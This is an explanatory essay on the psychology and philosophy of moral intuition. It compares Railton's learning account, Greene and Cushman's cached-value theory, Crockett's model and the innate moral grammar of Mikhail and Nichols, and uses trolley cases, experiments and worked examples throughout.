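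Infants depend on adults for nearly everything, so they need to predict adults more than anything else. Railton thinks this requires a map of social life that isn't centred on the infant, and he models it on how rats learn a maze. A rat forms one map of where things are in relation to itself and another that doesn't depend on its own position. While the rat rests, its brain replays routes through the maze, including shortcuts it has never taken. He argues that children build something similar for people. If an adult plays favourites and the child is the current favourite, a map centred on the child shows that adult as simply good. But favourites change, and a child who has noticed the favouritism will be better prepared when that happens.

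Railton explains why natural selection would produce creatures capable of impartial thought. To predict people well, a child has to correct for its own position, generalize to people it hasn't met, treat similar cases alike, and not just accept what the adults in charge believe about everyone. A child who does these things to predict what will happen comes close to meeting the first four criteria. Being able to judge strangers was probably useful to adults too, since many hunter-gatherers married outside their band and some moved between bands. In *Moral Learning as a Fundamental Cognitive Capacity*, Railton suggests that evolution may have needed to supply only a general ability to learn what to expect and how to value it, with no inborn moral dispositions.

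A swindler also has an excellent map of this kind, and uses it to find out what his victims want and fear. Someone can predict people accurately without caring about them, so the sixth criterion requires more than accurate prediction.

Railton's answer is that people assign values to the outcomes on the map through empathic simulation, the modern version of Hume's sympathy. In brain-imaging studies, adults showed similar, though not identical, activity when they received a mild electric shock, imagined receiving one, and watched or imagined someone else receiving one. The similarity seems to lie mainly in the pain's unpleasantness, and much less in its sensory detail. Railton takes this to mean that someone who imagines another person's pain represents it as bad in itself.

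The feeling could still be selfish, since an onlooker who is merely upset by the sight of someone in pain can end the discomfort by walking away. Psychologists call this reaction empathic distress, and distinguish it from empathic concern, a wish to relieve the other person's suffering. Immanuel Kant thought of sympathy as something like distress, and so gave it no moral importance. In most adults a distress-like response comes first, within about 60 to 400 milliseconds, but responses associated with taking another perspective follow at about 330 to 420 milliseconds. Railton regards the distress as an alarm that draws attention to the person in trouble, as fear draws attention to a threat. Hume argued that the enjoyment people get from having helped can't be their original motive, because ending someone's pain would not satisfy them unless they already wanted it to end.

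An experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues gives this some support. On the whole, adults paid more to spare a stranger a real electric shock than to spare themselves one. But they may also have been paying to avoid guilt, so the result doesn't prove that they cared about the stranger's pain for its own sake.

Simulation can also provide the errors that moral learning needs. Suppose a man teases a new colleague about her accent and expects her to laugh. Instead her face falls, and he feels some of her embarrassment. The gap between the reaction he imagined and the one he sees is a prediction error. It may change his idea of her and of newcomers in general, so that the next time he thinks of such a joke, it seems unkind, even though nobody has taught him a rule. But her reaction corrects only his estimate of how much the joke would hurt. If he believes that newcomers ought to toughen up,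 her embarrassment is no evidence against that.

A model of this kind is far too complicated for anyone to inspect. Railton compares it to a neural network with many layers, where only the top ones connect with conscious thought. People are conscious of a summary, such as a feeling that an action is wrong or that a plan looks shaky. They get a similar summary of their physical condition when they feel run down and can't say why. Railton's classroom polls on trolley cases led him to think these models cover the character of the person acting, as well as the action and its results.

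Railton uses the hidden model to defend people who can't justify a strong intuition. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. Most said this was wrong, and some insisted on it while admitting they had no convincing reason. Railton offers a parallel story in which a brother and sister play Russian roulette once, survive, and feel closer afterwards. The obvious objection is that they took a terrible risk for an evening's fun, and the good outcome doesn't excuse it. Railton thinks Julie and Mark also took serious risks, with their own feelings and with their family.

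The parallel holds only if people are responding to risk. Disgust that didn't depend on risk would lead them to condemn the siblings just as stubbornly. An experimenter could test this by making the story progressively safer and seeing whether people condemned the siblings less.

### The attorney and the nurse

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) argued against psychologists who treat moral intuitions as automatic, "button-pushing" responses. His main illustration, which Greene retells, is a fictional defence attorney in a murder trial. She has presented overwhelming evidence in her usual detached and meticulous style, but she senses that she isn't reaching the jury. The feeling grows until she gives up her prepared manner, looks each juror in the eye and speaks from the heart, and she wins the case. The jurors had found her cold and condescending. She only dimly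 senses this at first, and she works out what to do by moving back and forth between her feelings and conscious reasoning.

The attorney was used to a detached style, but her intuition was that she should drop it. A cached value would have favored keeping the style, since it had presumably won her cases before. Her unease also grew as the trial went on, so it was not a fixed reaction to being in court. Greene agrees that a lifetime of varied experience can shape an intuition, but thinks the intuition is inflexible by the time someone makes a decision. A person can overrule their horror at pushing the man in Footbridge but can't make the horror disappear. Railton's account succeeds only if moral intuitions often behave more like the attorney's unease than like this horror.

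The example has a more serious problem. The attorney's feeling was a forecast of what would persuade the jury, and she soon learned from the verdict whether she was right. An attorney with a guilty client could have had the same feeling and won in the same way.

*What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) describes a case from intensive care. A novice nurse noticed that a premature baby was lethargic and that its temperature had dropped a little, but she thought it was stable. An experienced nurse thought the baby "just looked funny", noticed its mottled skin and rounded belly, and told the doctor that it was in big trouble. The baby was developing an infection that would probably have killed it without immediate treatment. Nurses learn to recognize such cases by judging many babies and then learning from test results whether they were right,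 though they may never be able to state what they have learned as a rule.

Allman and Woodward also cite a gambling experiment in which people draw cards from several decks, some of which contain large wins but lose money overall. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly at the thought of the bad decks, and avoid them, before they can explain why. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, don't develop this reaction and keep drawing from the bad decks, sometimes even after they know they are losing.

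Like Woodward and Allman (2008), Railton thinks that moral intuitions depend on general abilities for understanding people, that learning shapes these intuitions, and that emotion can improve a judgment as well as distort it. Woodward and Allman's *Moral intuition* describes moral intuitions as part of a larger set of social intuitions that guide people through uncertain and rapidly changing encounters. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* treats their work and Railton's as a single "rational learning strategy" and argues that philosophers who appeal to intuitions still need to give some reason for trusting them.

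Allman and Woodward differ from Railton over what kind of process an intuition is. They distinguish slow, deliberate reasoning from fast processing that often involves emotion, and identify moral intuition with the fast kind. For Railton, the same learned model can produce an immediate feeling or support long deliberation, as it did for the attorney. The nurse mostly had to recognise a pattern she had met before, but Railton wants to explain how people can simulate situations that nobody has encountered.

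Unlike Allman and Woodward, Railton also takes on the harder task of showing how learning to predict people leads to impartial concern for them. Allman and Woodward describe social cognition as partly a matter of judging whether others may help or harm "oneself or those one cares about", and a person could become very good at this while remaining thoroughly partial. To explain impartial concern, Railton needs the uncentred map and the argument that sympathy is more than distress.

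Their defences of intuition also differ in scope. Allman and Woodward neither defend nor condemn intuition in general, but ask what useful information a particular intuition carries. Railton adopts Hume's broader argument that reasoning itself depends on the mind's habit of projecting beyond the evidence, so nobody can completely distrust that habit and still trust reason. This is a good argument for starting with some trust in moral intuitions, but it supports only provisional trust, like an infant's trust in its eyes, and an infant soon finds out when its eyes have misled it.

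### Prejudice from a skewed sample

Prejudices, like moral intuitions, are learned, quick, confident and hard to explain. Railton accepts this and blames the evidence people learn from. Everyone grows up in one family, in one part of one society, and so learns from a sample of people who may be quite unlike the rest.

Suppose that in each of two groups, one person in ten behaves badly. A child meets members of the first group every day and learns the correct figure. The child knows the second group only from stories, and people pass on 90 percent of the stories about bad behavior but only 10 percent of those about ordinary behavior. For every 100 members of the second group, the child hears about 9 of the 10 who behaved badly and 9 of the 90 who didn't. Although nothing is wrong with how the child learns, the child's estimate settles at 50 percent, five times the true figure, and more stories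 of the same kind will confirm it.

Some psychologists instead attribute prejudice to an inborn loyalty to one's own group. Railton grants that even infants tend to favour people who seem similar to them. But unconscious bias usually favours high-status groups, and members of low-status groups often share the low opinion of their own group. Group loyalty would not produce that pattern, but people who learn from the same society might well share its stereotypes.

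If people learn prejudice from a bad sample, a better one should help them unlearn it. A review of research on unconscious bias found that contact alone was less effective than having people from different groups work toward a common goal, with each side contributing, and take one another's perspective. This reduced unconscious bias even in some people who still expressed prejudice openly.

A representative sample can also mislead. If a society bars one group from its schools, a child who met every member of that group would learn, correctly, that few of them can read, and might conclude that they are stupid. Each meeting would strengthen that conclusion. To avoid the mistake, the child needs to understand what causes the difference. Railton can allow for this, because he thinks people learn about causes as well as values, but meeting more people will not by itself correct this kind of prejudice.

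Railton gives the example of changing attitudes toward gay people. Prejudice against them was strong for centuries in many societies, and some psychologists traced it to an evolved disgust reaction. In recent decades more gay people have been open about their sexuality, though the first to do so suffered greatly for it. Other people discovered that they had long been living and working alongside gay people. Support for gay marriage rose and measured unconscious bias fell, especially among the young.

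He describes this as learning from "old" evidence that people had put in a new category, which would help explain its speed. Someone who learns that a colleague of ten years is gay can immediately use those ten years of experience to form a view of gay colleagues.

### Experience or social pressure

Social pressure could also have produced much of this change. As acceptance spread, people who disapproved of gay relationships increasingly risked their friends' disapproval, and young people grew up with the new standard. If approval acts as a reward, people can learn to conform through the same process of prediction and error by which they learn what gay people are like. The change is therefore compatible with either explanation or a mixture of both.

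Two details count in Railton's favour. The first people to be open about their sexuality did so against strong social pressure, so pressure to accept them can't explain how the change began. People's unconscious associations also changed, though someone who only wants to avoid disapproval has more reason to watch what they say than to change those associations. The second detail is weaker evidence than it looks, because Railton thinks people absorb unconscious bias from their culture. Friendlier portrayals on television could have shifted the associations of people who knew no gay people.

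Better evidence would come from comparing people who lived under the same social pressure. If experience of gay people was the main cause of the change in attitudes, those who learned that a friend or relative was gay should have changed their minds more than neighbours who didn't. Because gay people are more likely to confide in those they expect to be accepting, researchers would have to measure the same people's attitudes before and after they found out. Railton offers no such comparison. His example shows that an old prejudice can fade quickly, but not that experience of gay people was the main cause.

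If people changed their minds because they had come to know gay people better, their new intuitions are more accurate forecasts than their old ones. If they mainly followed their friends, the same process could have made them less accepting, and their judgments would reflect what is popular. Railton can cite young children who refuse a teacher's order to hurt a classmate as a sign that moral learning is more than conformity, but refusing an order to cause obvious harm is easier than noticing a harm that everyone around you ignores.

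Experience and pressure probably worked together. The pressure on gay people to hide also kept everyone else from learning what they were like. Each person who came out gave others evidence and made it a little safer for the next person to do the same.

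## Moral intuitions as habits of feeling

Railton thinks moral intuitions come from a learned model of people and situations, which can take account of the facts of a new case. Cushman and Greene think many of them are simpler. On their view, experience attaches good or bad feelings to types of action, such as hitting or lying, and the feelings return whenever a similar action comes up. These feelings are cached values, like the one that keeps a rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A cached value is a forecast in one sense, because it sums up how a type of action has turned out before, but knowing what a particular action will do doesn't change it. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett independently reached much the same view in *Models of morality* (2013).

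### From emotion and reason to actions and outcomes

The idea grew out of a theory that Greene and his colleagues proposed in 2001, which explained people's different verdicts on Switch and Footbridge as a conflict between emotion and reason. Reasoning favours saving five people in both cases, but the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off an automatic emotional reaction against it. Several later findings fit this theory. People who approve of the killing in cases like Footbridge take longer to say so when they have to do a distracting mental task at the same time. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that seems to bring feelings into decisions, approve of the killing more often than other people do.

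Cushman accepts that two processes are at work but thinks "emotion" and "reason" are the wrong names for them. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move anyone to act unless they also care about the people, so the process that favours pushing needs feeling too. And the reaction against pushing requires some thought, because the mind has to tell pushing a man from pulling a lever before it can react differently to them. Cushman proposes that one process assigns value to actions and the other to outcomes. Someone might refuse to deceive a friend because lying is wrong, which values the action, or because the lie would hurt him in the end, which values the outcome. He identifies the first process with model-free learning and the second with model-based learning.

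Greene adopted this proposal and gave up part of his theory. He had suggested that people are born with a mechanism, the "myopic module", that reacts specifically to up-close violence. He now thinks that people mostly learn the reaction, and that it comes from the brain's general system for habits. But he still considers the reaction myopic, because it responds to harm that is part of a person's plan and ignores harm that the plan causes only as a side effect.

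Greene doesn't think the reaction is any more trustworthy if it is learned rather than produced by an innate module. An animal born afraid of its predators benefits from its ancestors' trial and error, and this inherited fear may be more reliable than anything it could learn in its own lifetime. Greene thinks the important question is whether the lessons, inherited or learned, fit the case at hand.

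### The value of a shove

The update rule shows how a shove could come to feel bad. Suppose a child starts with no feelings about shoving, and every shove the child gives or sees has a value of −10 because it leads to tears, injury or scolding. With the café customer's learning rate of 0.2, ten shoves bring the estimate to −8.9. Flipping a switch rarely causes harm, so its value stays near zero. When this child grows up and reads about Footbridge, comparing the modelled outcomes favours pushing, since five lives would be saved and one lost. But the cached value of shoving is still −8.9, whether the push would save fifty people or nobody.

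Cached values depend on context, so the theory doesn't predict that every shove feels terrible. Cushman gives the example of swinging a hammer, which feels fine when the target is a nail and awful when it is someone's shin. People who have never pushed anyone off a bridge can still learn these values from playground shoves, films, and parents who tell them what happens when people get hurt.

The theory could also explain why most people think it is worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote, though the victim dies either way. People learn cached values mainly for the actions available in a situation, and much less for doing nothing. Only a person who thinks about the outcome will fully feel how bad it is to withhold the antidote. In a brain-imaging study that Cushman cites, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly showed more activity in regions that support deliberate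 control. The researchers found no such relationship for harmful actions.

Crockett adds a third influence, the fixed reflexes that lead people and animals to approach good things and to withdraw or freeze when they expect something bad. Psychologists call these Pavlovian responses. She treats the model, the cached value and the reflex as experts who each vote for an action, and the combined vote determines how likely a person is to choose it. In Footbridge, the model favors pushing the man, while the cached value and the reflex count against it. More people approve if the bystander can instead flip a switch that opens a trapdoor and drops the man onto the track, presumably because flipping switches has a harmless history and involves no bodily struggle.

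However, people still judge the trapdoor to be worse than diverting the trolley in Switch, although both require only flipping a switch. In the trapdoor case the man's body stops the trolley, so harming him is the means of saving the five. In Switch the worker's death is a side effect, and the plan would work even if the sidetrack were empty. According to Cushman, this distinction accounts for about half the difference between people's verdicts on Switch and Footbridge.

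He explains it by treating the choice of a goal as an action that can have a cached value. A person who stops a trolley with a man's body has to adopt the goal of harming him, and adopting that goal has usually ended badly. A person who diverts a trolley only has to adopt the goal of diverting it, which has no such history.

In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, the psychologist Alisabeth Ayars (2016) points out a gap in this explanation. ("Deontological" judgments condemn an act for what it is, whatever good it does.) Someone who diverts the trolley knows that it will kill the worker. Cushman's explanation works only if habits aren't affected by harm that people foresee but don't intend, or if such harm has turned out better for them in the past than harm they intended. Ayars finds little evidence that habits aren't affected by it. It also doesn't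 usually turn out better, since the victim suffers just as much, and a child who pulls one thing off a shelf, knowing that the rest will fall and break, usually gets into trouble.

Crockett's explanation avoids this problem. She suggests that people reflexively cut short a line of thought when it reaches something awful, so whatever comes after counts for less. Suppose each life counts as 1, and cutting a thought short halves the weight of everything from the death onward. In Switch the rescue doesn't depend on the death, so it keeps its full weight, and diverting the trolley is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor case the rescue comes about through the death and loses half its weight too, so dropping the man is worth 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. This explains why the trapdoor seems worse than Switch, but not why anyone would reject it outright, because 2 is still more than zero. Halving the weights again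 would only bring it to 1. For people to reject the trapdoor outright, the reflex or a cached value must also count against dropping the man.

### Harmless acts that look harmful

If an action can feel bad apart from its outcome, it should feel bad even when people know it will do no harm. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this by asking volunteers to pretend to hurt someone. The volunteers hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a disabled handgun at his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The researchers told them each time that the act was pretend and would hurt nobody.

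Of the study's 108 participants, some performed these acts, some watched someone else perform them, and the rest performed harmless acts with similar movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. Before each act, participants spent a minute thinking about it. The researchers measured the resistance of the participants' blood vessels, which rises when the vessels narrow under unpleasant stress. The table gives the average change from each group's resting level.

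| Group | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed a harmless act | 29 | −28 |

People who were about to perform a pretend harm reacted more than twice as strongly as people who were about to watch one. The gap appeared before the first act, when nobody had yet done or seen anything, so physical effort can't explain it. Cushman and colleagues argue that picturing a real injury doesn't explain it either, because the people who watched should have pictured one too, yet they reacted about as mildly as the people with the imaginary nails.

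This is good evidence that performing such an act is unpleasant in a way that watching it isn't, but weaker evidence that the unpleasantness is a cached value. Holding the gun may make an injury easier to picture. Pretending to shoot a stranger at an experimenter's request is also awkward, and spectators avoid that awkwardness. The measurements varied widely, and the researchers dropped 33 participants from the physical results, mostly because of equipment problems and errors. Participants who performed the pretend harms rated their mood afterward as no worse than those who watched.

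The researchers also asked the participants about cases in which someone kills one person to save many. Those whose blood vessels had reacted more strongly were less willing to approve (a correlation of −0.32). But in a separate study in the same paper, the researchers measured people's reactions to counting backward in sevens, and the correlation with approval of throwing someone off a sinking lifeboat was almost the same (−0.31). People who are easily stressed may simply be more reluctant to approve of killing, whether or not they have a special aversion to violent acts.

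Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman dealt with this problem better in a later survey. They asked people how upset they would be by a harmless imitation of violence, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by a real injury they only witnessed, such as a football player breaking a leg. Discomfort with the imitations strongly predicted disapproval of killing one person to save several, even when two years separated the two sets of questions. Discomfort with the injuries predicted it weakly or not at all. Discomfort with the imitations was also slightly related to disapproval in cases like Switch, where the death is a side effect. If that result holds up, the habit is more sensitive to side effects than Greene believes.

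### Aversion without condemnation

Probably nobody in the fake-gun experiment thought they were doing something wrong, however unpleasant they found it. Ayars takes this as a sign that aversion alone doesn't produce a moral judgment. She imagines a man caught in an armed robbery at his usual coffee shop. He may dread coffee shops for the rest of his life, but he won't think their customers are behaving immorally. She suggests that people condemn an act when they dislike it and also recognise that it breaks a rule. Cushman's theory would then explain part of the judgment, but it would lose much of its simplicity, since it was meant to do without stored moral rules.

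Cushman doesn't claim that learning explains every aversion to a type of action. The aversion to incest seems to be partly innate, and depends on cues such as growing up in the same household. He also accepts that people consciously follow some rules about actions, such as a ban on eating pork, and teach them to others in words.

Ayars also argues that if people learn to condemn the push in Footbridge from their experience of violence, people with different experiences should judge it differently. Boys fight more and watch more violence than girls, and poorer people see more violence than richer people. Yet about 90 percent of people condemn the push, with little difference between cultures or levels of education. In an online study of 8,778 people, men were only slightly more willing than women to approve in such cases.

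One reply is that, under the update rule, a value estimate depends on how shoves turn out and, after the first few, hardly at all on how many there have been. A sheltered child who has seen ten bad shoves already values a shove at −8.9, and a child who has seen a thousand values it at −10. The proportion of shoves that end well should matter instead. Boys probably do more of their shoving in play than girls do. If so, the theory predicts that men will find the push slightly less objectionable than women do, and they did. A better test would compare people who have experienced very different outcomes from shoves, such as rugby players and victims of assault.

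Her evidence about unusual ways of pushing is harder to answer. Cushman predicted that an act that typically causes harm will seem worse than one that rarely does, even when both involve the same force and contact. Greene and colleagues had already found that people condemn pushing the man with a long pole as much as pushing him by hand, though hardly anyone has seen a person hurt by being pushed with a pole. Perhaps people treat the pole as just another way of pushing. But the more broadly a defender of the theory defines the action, the less the verdict depends on experience with particular movements, and the more it resembles a general rule against attacking people.

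### Good data and a good trainer

Greene thinks cached values can be good guides, like a camera's automatic settings, which take good pictures in ordinary light. They are reliable under his two conditions, good data and a good trainer. He counts a trainer as good if its feedback matches "the values that we—the ultimate evaluators, whoever we happen to be—hold". Whether training is good therefore depends on the aim. For example, a fishing instructor who teaches people to catch the tastiest fish is a bad trainer for learners who want the fish that sell best.

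Greene expects both conditions to hold fairly well in everyday life, where the usual moral problem is balancing one person's interests against the group's. Children get plenty of practice with hitting, lying and sharing, and the people around them mostly reward what helps everyone get along.

Greene expects moral feelings to be unreliable in unusual cases. Our feeling about shoving someone was trained by experience of real shoves, so it is a poor guide to the one in Footbridge. He makes the same point about the philosopher John Rawls's objection that utilitarianism could approve of slavery if slavery made people happier overall. Greene asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life to own one for the other half. If nobody would, a world in which slavery increased happiness would be nothing like ours, and our horror at real slavery would be little help in judging it.

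People may nevertheless build theories on such feelings. Greene imagines a rat that presses its lever when it isn't hungry and says it does so out of duty. A more careful rat notices that pressing helps no one and stops, though stopping feels slightly wrong. The comparison assumes that a shove is bad only because of its usual consequences. Someone who thinks that killing an innocent person is wrong in itself will reply that Footbridge has the same wrong-making feature as any other murder, and that the data represent it well.

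Greene expects the trainer to be bad in disputes between groups. People who disagree about abortion or capital punishment often have opposite gut feelings, and at least one side must be mistaken. Each side learned its feelings among people who approved of them. Even on a factual question such as climate change, people can learn that their friends disapprove of believing in it, or of doubting it. By Greene's definition, though, a community that rewards its members for sharing its values is a good trainer for those members. It is a bad one only by the standard of a wider "we" that includes the other side, and he needs a reason to prefer that standard.

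Greene accepts Railton's point that attitudes toward gay people changed quickly as people came to know them, but he doubts that the case is typical. Some gay children are born into families hostile to gay people, so the conflict arises within groups as well as between them. A white couple with strong racial prejudices will not unexpectedly find that their child is Black. Greene thinks this difference may be why attitudes toward race have changed more slowly.

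If he is right, the quality of human judgment data depends heavily on the subject. A reward model would learn fairly well-trained intuitions from judgments about everyday conduct, but poor ones from judgments about rare emergencies or divisive political questions. Collecting more judgments about those emergencies or questions wouldn't help, because the people giving them share the same gaps in experience or the same loyalties.

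### Would the habit fade?

Greene objects that an intuition, like that of Railton's attorney, is inflexible at the moment of decision, however flexibly the person learned it. He refines his comparison by imagining a smart camera that adjusts its automatic settings according to which pictures its owner keeps. The camera learns from years of use, but in automatic mode it takes the next picture with the settings it has now. For people, deliberating longer doesn't necessarily help, because a strong bad feeling can dominate a careful decision as easily as a hasty one.

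Railton replies that if the feeling about Footbridge were only a cached value, it should fade, just as his habit of flipping the cellar switch would wear away after a few weeks without a working bulb. People who reflect on Footbridge for years always assume that pushing saves five lives, yet pushing still feels wrong to them. He takes this as a sign that the feeling comes from something more responsive than habit.

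A defender of cached values could answer that reflecting on an outcome is different from experiencing it. Railton actually flips the switch and sees the cellar stay dark. Philosophers don't push anyone off bridges and see five people survive, and the shoves they see in ordinary life keep ending badly.

This answer is less convincing if imagination can also train habits, as Crockett thinks it can. Some learning algorithms use a model to simulate actions, then update cached values from the simulated results. She suggests that people may learn in this way to recoil from violent acts they have never performed, and that this would let deontological judgments adapt when the world changes. Ordinary shoves shouldn't prevent that adaptation, since cached values depend on context, and a trolley bridge is a very different context from a playground.

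But imagining Footbridge may not be rewarding. The man's fall is vivid, while the five workers just carry on with their day. If the fall feels like −10 and the rescue like +4, each rehearsal produces a reward of −6 and keeps the aversion in place. A fixed reflex of the kind Crockett describes wouldn't fade at all. So the persistence of the feeling doesn't rule out habit, though it makes the simplest version of the theory less plausible.

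In the fake-gun study, Cushman and colleagues found no significant decline in people's reactions from the earlier acts to the later ones, but each person performed each act only once. Researchers could ask one group to fire the fake gun every day for a month and another only to imagine firing it harmlessly, then measure both groups' reactions again. If imagined practice weakened the reaction as much as real practice, Railton's argument would be much stronger.

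Greene concedes that some moral intuitions may not be cached values. Rats navigate with internal maps, presumably without deliberating, and people may have unconscious models of right and wrong in the same sense. He thinks such models would be inflexible too, because conscious thought can't change them. He compares them to a native speaker's sense of grammar, which Railton uses to show how much an intuition can contain. If the rules of English changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong, whereas a driver who hears that a party has moved can change route immediately.

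Grammar may be a poor comparison for moral feelings, because some moral feelings change immediately. A man who is annoyed with a colleague for snapping at him may stop being annoyed as soon as he hears that her mother died that morning. His unconscious model evidently took in a fact he learned consciously. Greene could reply that the model could already handle this kind of fact, since people have practice at making allowances for grief but not with a shove that is certain to save five lives.

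## Moral competence as knowledge of rules

Railton and Greene both compare moral intuition to a native speaker's sense of grammar, though they draw opposite lessons from it. Other researchers take the comparison more literally. They think moral competence, the ability to recognise what matters morally in new situations and respond well, consists of knowing rules. People apply these rules without being able to state them, as speakers do with rules of grammar. If so, someone who senses that an action is wrong has noticed that it breaks a rule, and doesn't need to predict how good or bad anything will be.

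These researchers disagree about where the rules come from. John Mikhail, Marc Hauser and Susan Dwyer think people are born with the most basic ones. Shaun Nichols thinks children work them out from examples, using the same kind of statistical reasoning that helps them learn what words mean.

### An innate moral grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to learn a language unless they are born knowing the general form of human grammar. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls suggested that moral judgment might work in a similar way, and Mikhail, a legal scholar, defended the suggestion in his 2011 book *Elements of Moral Cognition*. In a review with the same title, Phelan writes that Mikhail sets out the main parts of Chomsky's theory and then shows that they have counterparts in moral theory.

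The main argument for innate moral principles is that children know more than anyone teaches them. Even three-year-olds have a subtle understanding of rules. Adults distinguish intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen, and have views about unreasonable risks and the duty to rescue. Yet recorded conversations suggest that parents give young children little explicit moral instruction, and that it mostly consists of phrases like "No!" and "Don't!" A child who hears "Don't hit your brother" could take this to forbid hitting brothers, hitting anyone, causing pain, or letting a brother come to harm. Most adults couldn't explain the finer distinctions. Nativists, who think that such knowledge is innate, conclude that children must supply the distinctions themselves.

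Moral rules also differ between societies. Hauser explained this by proposing that the innate principles have settings that the local culture fixes in childhood. He thought a second morality would therefore be as hard to acquire as a second language. The change in attitudes toward gay people counts against this. May (2023) points out in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* that American polls show attitudes changing across a wide range of age groups, so many people must have changed their minds as adults.

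Dwyer has admitted that the form and content of the innate principles remain a mystery. Mikhail is more specific. He thinks that before people judge a story such as Switch, they unconsciously turn it into a structural description, much as a listener works out who did what to whom in a sentence. This takes five steps:

1. List the acts and events in the story in order of time.
2. Connect causes with their effects.
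3. Label the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
4. Work out what the person intends. Without evidence to the contrary, assume that the person is aiming at the good effect. Whatever leads to that effect is a means, and whatever branches off along the way is a side effect.
5. Pick out any acts that fall under a general ban, such as killing people or touching them without their consent, which lawyers call battery.

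The principle of double effect then determines the verdict. It permits an otherwise banned act if the person does not intend the banned harm as a goal or a means, the good effects outweigh the bad ones, and there is no better way to achieve the good effects.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| First act | Pushing a lever | Pushing a man |
| What saves the five | The trolley changes track | The man's body stops the trolley |
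| Banned acts | Killing the worker | Battery, then killing the man |
| Role in the plan | Killing is a side effect | Battery is a means |
| Do the good effects outweigh the bad? | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Permissible | Wrong |

Battery is important in Footbridge because the bystander can't deny intending to shove the man, but could deny intending his death. The plan needs only the man's weight, and the bystander would be glad if he survived.

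This derivation gives the usual verdicts without relying on anyone's past experience of shoving. It also explains why people condemn pushing the man with a pole as much as pushing him by hand, which was hard to explain with Cushman's theory of habits. It explains the trapdoor case less well. Dropping the man onto the track uses his body against his will just as pushing him does, so the two should be equally wrong, but people object less to the trapdoor.

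Hauser also thought that the moral verdict comes first and then causes the emotion. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage are more willing to approve of the killing.

### What a child needs before the rule

Railton bases his reply to the nativists on Hume's point that a rule doesn't specify when to apply it. A baby born with a rule against intentional harm would still have to recognise harm and distinguish a deliberate shove from a stumble before it could use the rule. Railton thinks children learn to do this from experience, and that they learn to recognise risk, benefit and cooperation the same way. By twelve months, for example, they can tell an adult who is unable to do something from one who is unwilling. A child who can use the innate rule has therefore already learned to notice much of what matters morally, and may not need the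 rule.

He makes the same argument about language. An innate grammar would be no use to infants until they could tell which sounds were speech, divide the speech into words, and guess what adults were referring to. They learn all this with hardly any instruction. At eight months they can already find the words in a stream of speech by tracking which sounds tend to follow which. If general learning can do this with so little evidence, a shortage of evidence is a weaker reason to posit innate rules.

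Chomsky's argument is controversial even among people who study language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* describes efforts by researchers in many fields to explain how children could learn language without innate grammar. AI language models now write grammatical sentences although nobody built a grammar into them, but they learn from far more language than any child hears, so their success does not show what a child could learn.

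Railton's reply shows that innate rules would not be enough for moral competence, but Mikhail can accept this. The second and fourth steps of his derivation already require knowledge of causes and intentions, and children could learn to recognise these without learning the principle that depends on them. A child who can tell a means from a side effect still needs some reason to treat them differently. The victim suffers as much either way, so a learner who predicted only harm and benefit would have no such reason. Railton's best answer is that people also form expectations about the person who acts. Someone willing to use another person's body to stop a trolley may be more dangerous to have around than someone who diverts the trolley.

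### The size principle

Nichols agrees with the nativists that moral rules contain fine distinctions, but he thinks children can learn these from the examples they hear. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) borrows an idea from research on how children learn words. Suppose a child hears an unfamiliar word three times and sees a Dalmatian each time. The child should suspect that the word means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog", because if it meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence.

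The same reasoning applies to rules. Imagine a girl at a new nursery who is trying to work out a rule about mess. A narrow rule would forbid making a mess, and would cover four kinds of violation: spilling water, scattering toys, scribbling on tables and treading mud indoors. A broad rule would also forbid leaving a mess that someone else had made. It would cover the same four kinds plus four matching kinds of neglect, which makes eight. The teacher points out three violations, and in each case a child made the mess. If all the kinds a rule covers are equally likely to come up, the probability of getting these three examples is:

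Narrow rule: (1/4)³ = 1/64

Broad rule: (1/8)³ = 1/512

The examples favour the narrow rule by 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1. If the girl began with no preference between the rules, she should now be about 89 percent sure of the narrow one. Even if she began by thinking the broad rule four times as likely, she should now favour the narrow one by 2 to 1. When several rules fit all the examples, each new example favours the rule that covers the fewest cases, which is known as the size principle. The girl can therefore infer the narrow rule without ever hearing that leaving a mess is allowed. But if the teacher scolds someone for walking past a spill, the girl can reject the narrow rule at once, because it doesn't cover that case.

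The distinction between intended and foreseen harm has the same structure. In May's example, one pupil makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another sets off the fire alarm, knowing the noise will make a classmate cry. A rule against intended harm covers only the first pupil, while a rule against any foreseen harm covers both. If children hear only about cases like the diversion, they should infer the narrower rule, which forbids pushing the man in Footbridge and permits pulling the lever in Switch. Nichols can therefore reach much the same verdicts as Mikhail without an innate principle.

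But the calculation assumes that adults choose their examples from everything the rule forbids. Adults notice a child who spills water more readily than a child who walks past a puddle. If they comment only on what children do, the girl at the nursery would hear the same three examples under either rule, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1. A careful learner has to consider how adults selected the examples. Railton cites evidence that infants do something like this by 15 months when they generalise about causes, but learning about moral rules may be harder.

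Children also hear complaints about omissions and side effects. May notes that people often wrong one another by failing to pay debts, leaving dishes unwashed or forgetting birthdays. Nichols's theory can allow for this, since one clear example is enough to show that a rule is broad. But the theory then predicts that each rule's scope will depend on what adults complain about, and testing that prediction requires counting their complaints.

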